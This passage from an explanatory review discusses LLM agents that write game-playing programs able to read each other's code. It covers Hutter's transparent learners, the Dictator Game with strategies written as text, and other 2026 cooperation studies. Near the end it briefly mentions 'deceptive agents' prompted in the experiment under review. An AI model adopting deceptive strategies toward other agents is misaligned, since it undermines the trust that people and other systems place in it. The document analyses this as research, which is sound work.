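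When a program uses random numbers, the right answer can change from run to run. A program that cooperates with probability 95% in each round has about a 60% chance of cooperating in all ten rounds. This may partly explain why the models were less accurate on such programs.

Finally, strategies written for Axelrod-style tournaments respond to moves, not code, so a model could score well in these tournaments without being able to work out what DupocBot or the grounded FairBot would do against a program that also reads code.

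### An earlier experiment with transparent learners

Before language models could write such programs, *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) studied much simpler learners that could predict each other. Only one kind of learner in the paper fails to converge to cooperation, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite the paper as showing that transparent learners don't converge to it.

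Hutter's learners play one round at a time and adjust their policies after each. Four probabilities define a policy: the chance of simulating the opponent, the chance of cooperating without a simulation, and the chances of cooperating after a simulated C and after a simulated D. The grounded FairBot is one such policy. The payoffs are proportional to 4, 3, 1 and 0.

A *naive* learner changes its policy in whatever direction would raise its score if the opponent's policy stayed the same. Two naive learners end up always defecting. Even if they start close to the grounded FairBot, cooperation begins to break down after a few hundred steps:

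1. Each learner faces an opponent that nearly always copies the simulated move but occasionally defects at random.
2. Copying these random defections leads to further defections, so it pays slightly more to cooperate without simulating.
3. As both learners simulate less, cooperation brings less of a reward, and defection starts to pay.

An *opponent-aware* learner also calculates how its own change will affect the opponent's next change. It can therefore account for the benefit of rewarding cooperation, which teaches the opponent to cooperate more. When the learners assumed the opponent's steps were about three times their real size, they almost always reached mutual cooperation within 1,000 steps. Two of them averaged about 2.98 points out of a possible 3.

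Among agents that rewrite their programs between matches, one that only replies to the opponent's last program is like the naive learner, and one that considers the opponent's next program is like the opponent-aware learner. The comparison is loose, because Hutter's learners calculate the effect exactly from a formula, while a language model has to estimate how another model will respond to its code. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes M-FOS, a later method that influences an opponent's learning without an explicit model of the opponent.

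Accounting for the opponent's learning helped much less in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way. With the setting that worked best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two learners did little better than if one had always given way to the other. In some simplified versions, each learner acted as if the other would give way, so neither did, and they reached the worst outcome.

### Newer models and other prompts

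As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a rerun of the main experiment with newer models. Several 2026 studies use newer models but change the opponent, the game or the access to code.

The most similar experiment, in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, August 2026), uses short texts in plain English as strategies. The first player sees the second player's text, then either shares a sum equally or takes all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both texts and decides which choice the first player's strategy implies. Each pair plays twice, swapping roles.

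The best of nine strategies shared exactly when its opponent would share with it. "Always share" came eighth and "always take" came last. When two copies of the winning strategy play each other, they raise the same problem as two programs that simulate each other. The model decided that the copies share with each other, without using a random stop or a formal proof.

The game also favors cooperation more than the Prisoner's Dilemma does. With a sum of 60 and Glass's formula for the value of each extra unit, sharing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.68, and receiving a share raises it by 3.43, about five times as much. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator lowers a player's own payoff by 2 points, and the other player's cooperation raises a cooperator's payoff by 3, or 1.5 times as much.

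In *RevengeBench* (June 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to beat a fixed opponent. Depending on the condition, the model sees the opponent's real code, a reconstruction of it, or no code. This design can measure how much seeing the code helps, which the Kimi K2 experiment couldn't do. But because the opponent never rewrites its program, the model has no reason to consider how its current code will affect the opponent's next program. In *CodeClash* (2025), both sides rewrite their programs between rounds, but normally neither sees the other's code.

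In other recent work, players see only past moves. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (February 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies as Python programs that take the game's history as input. In an example from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model had to infer its opponent's type from moves alone. By round 14, it had concluded that the opponent always cooperates, and its probability of defecting then rose sharply. Defecting is the right reply to such an opponent, but one game is little evidence of how often models find it.

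Results from Kimi K2 may not carry over to other models. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had language models write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and compete in a simulated population. According to *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), GPT-4o favoured aggressive agents more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026) reports that cooperation still differs between providers and between generations of models.

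Another weakness is that each average comes from only ten runs. The ten matches within a run are not independent, because each program responds to the ones before it. More runs would have been affordable, since all the experiments together cost less than $50. The agents could also read each other's complete code, whereas real agents may have only the partial information that Duclaux and colleagues model.

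The wording of a prompt may also matter. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a test that varies how the prompt presents the agent's persona, the rules and the record of past moves, while keeping the ten-round game the same. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026) uses the same game with GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, and runs each condition 30 times. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used only one wording for each of their three instructions, so part of the difference between cooperative and deceptive agents could come from the phrasing.
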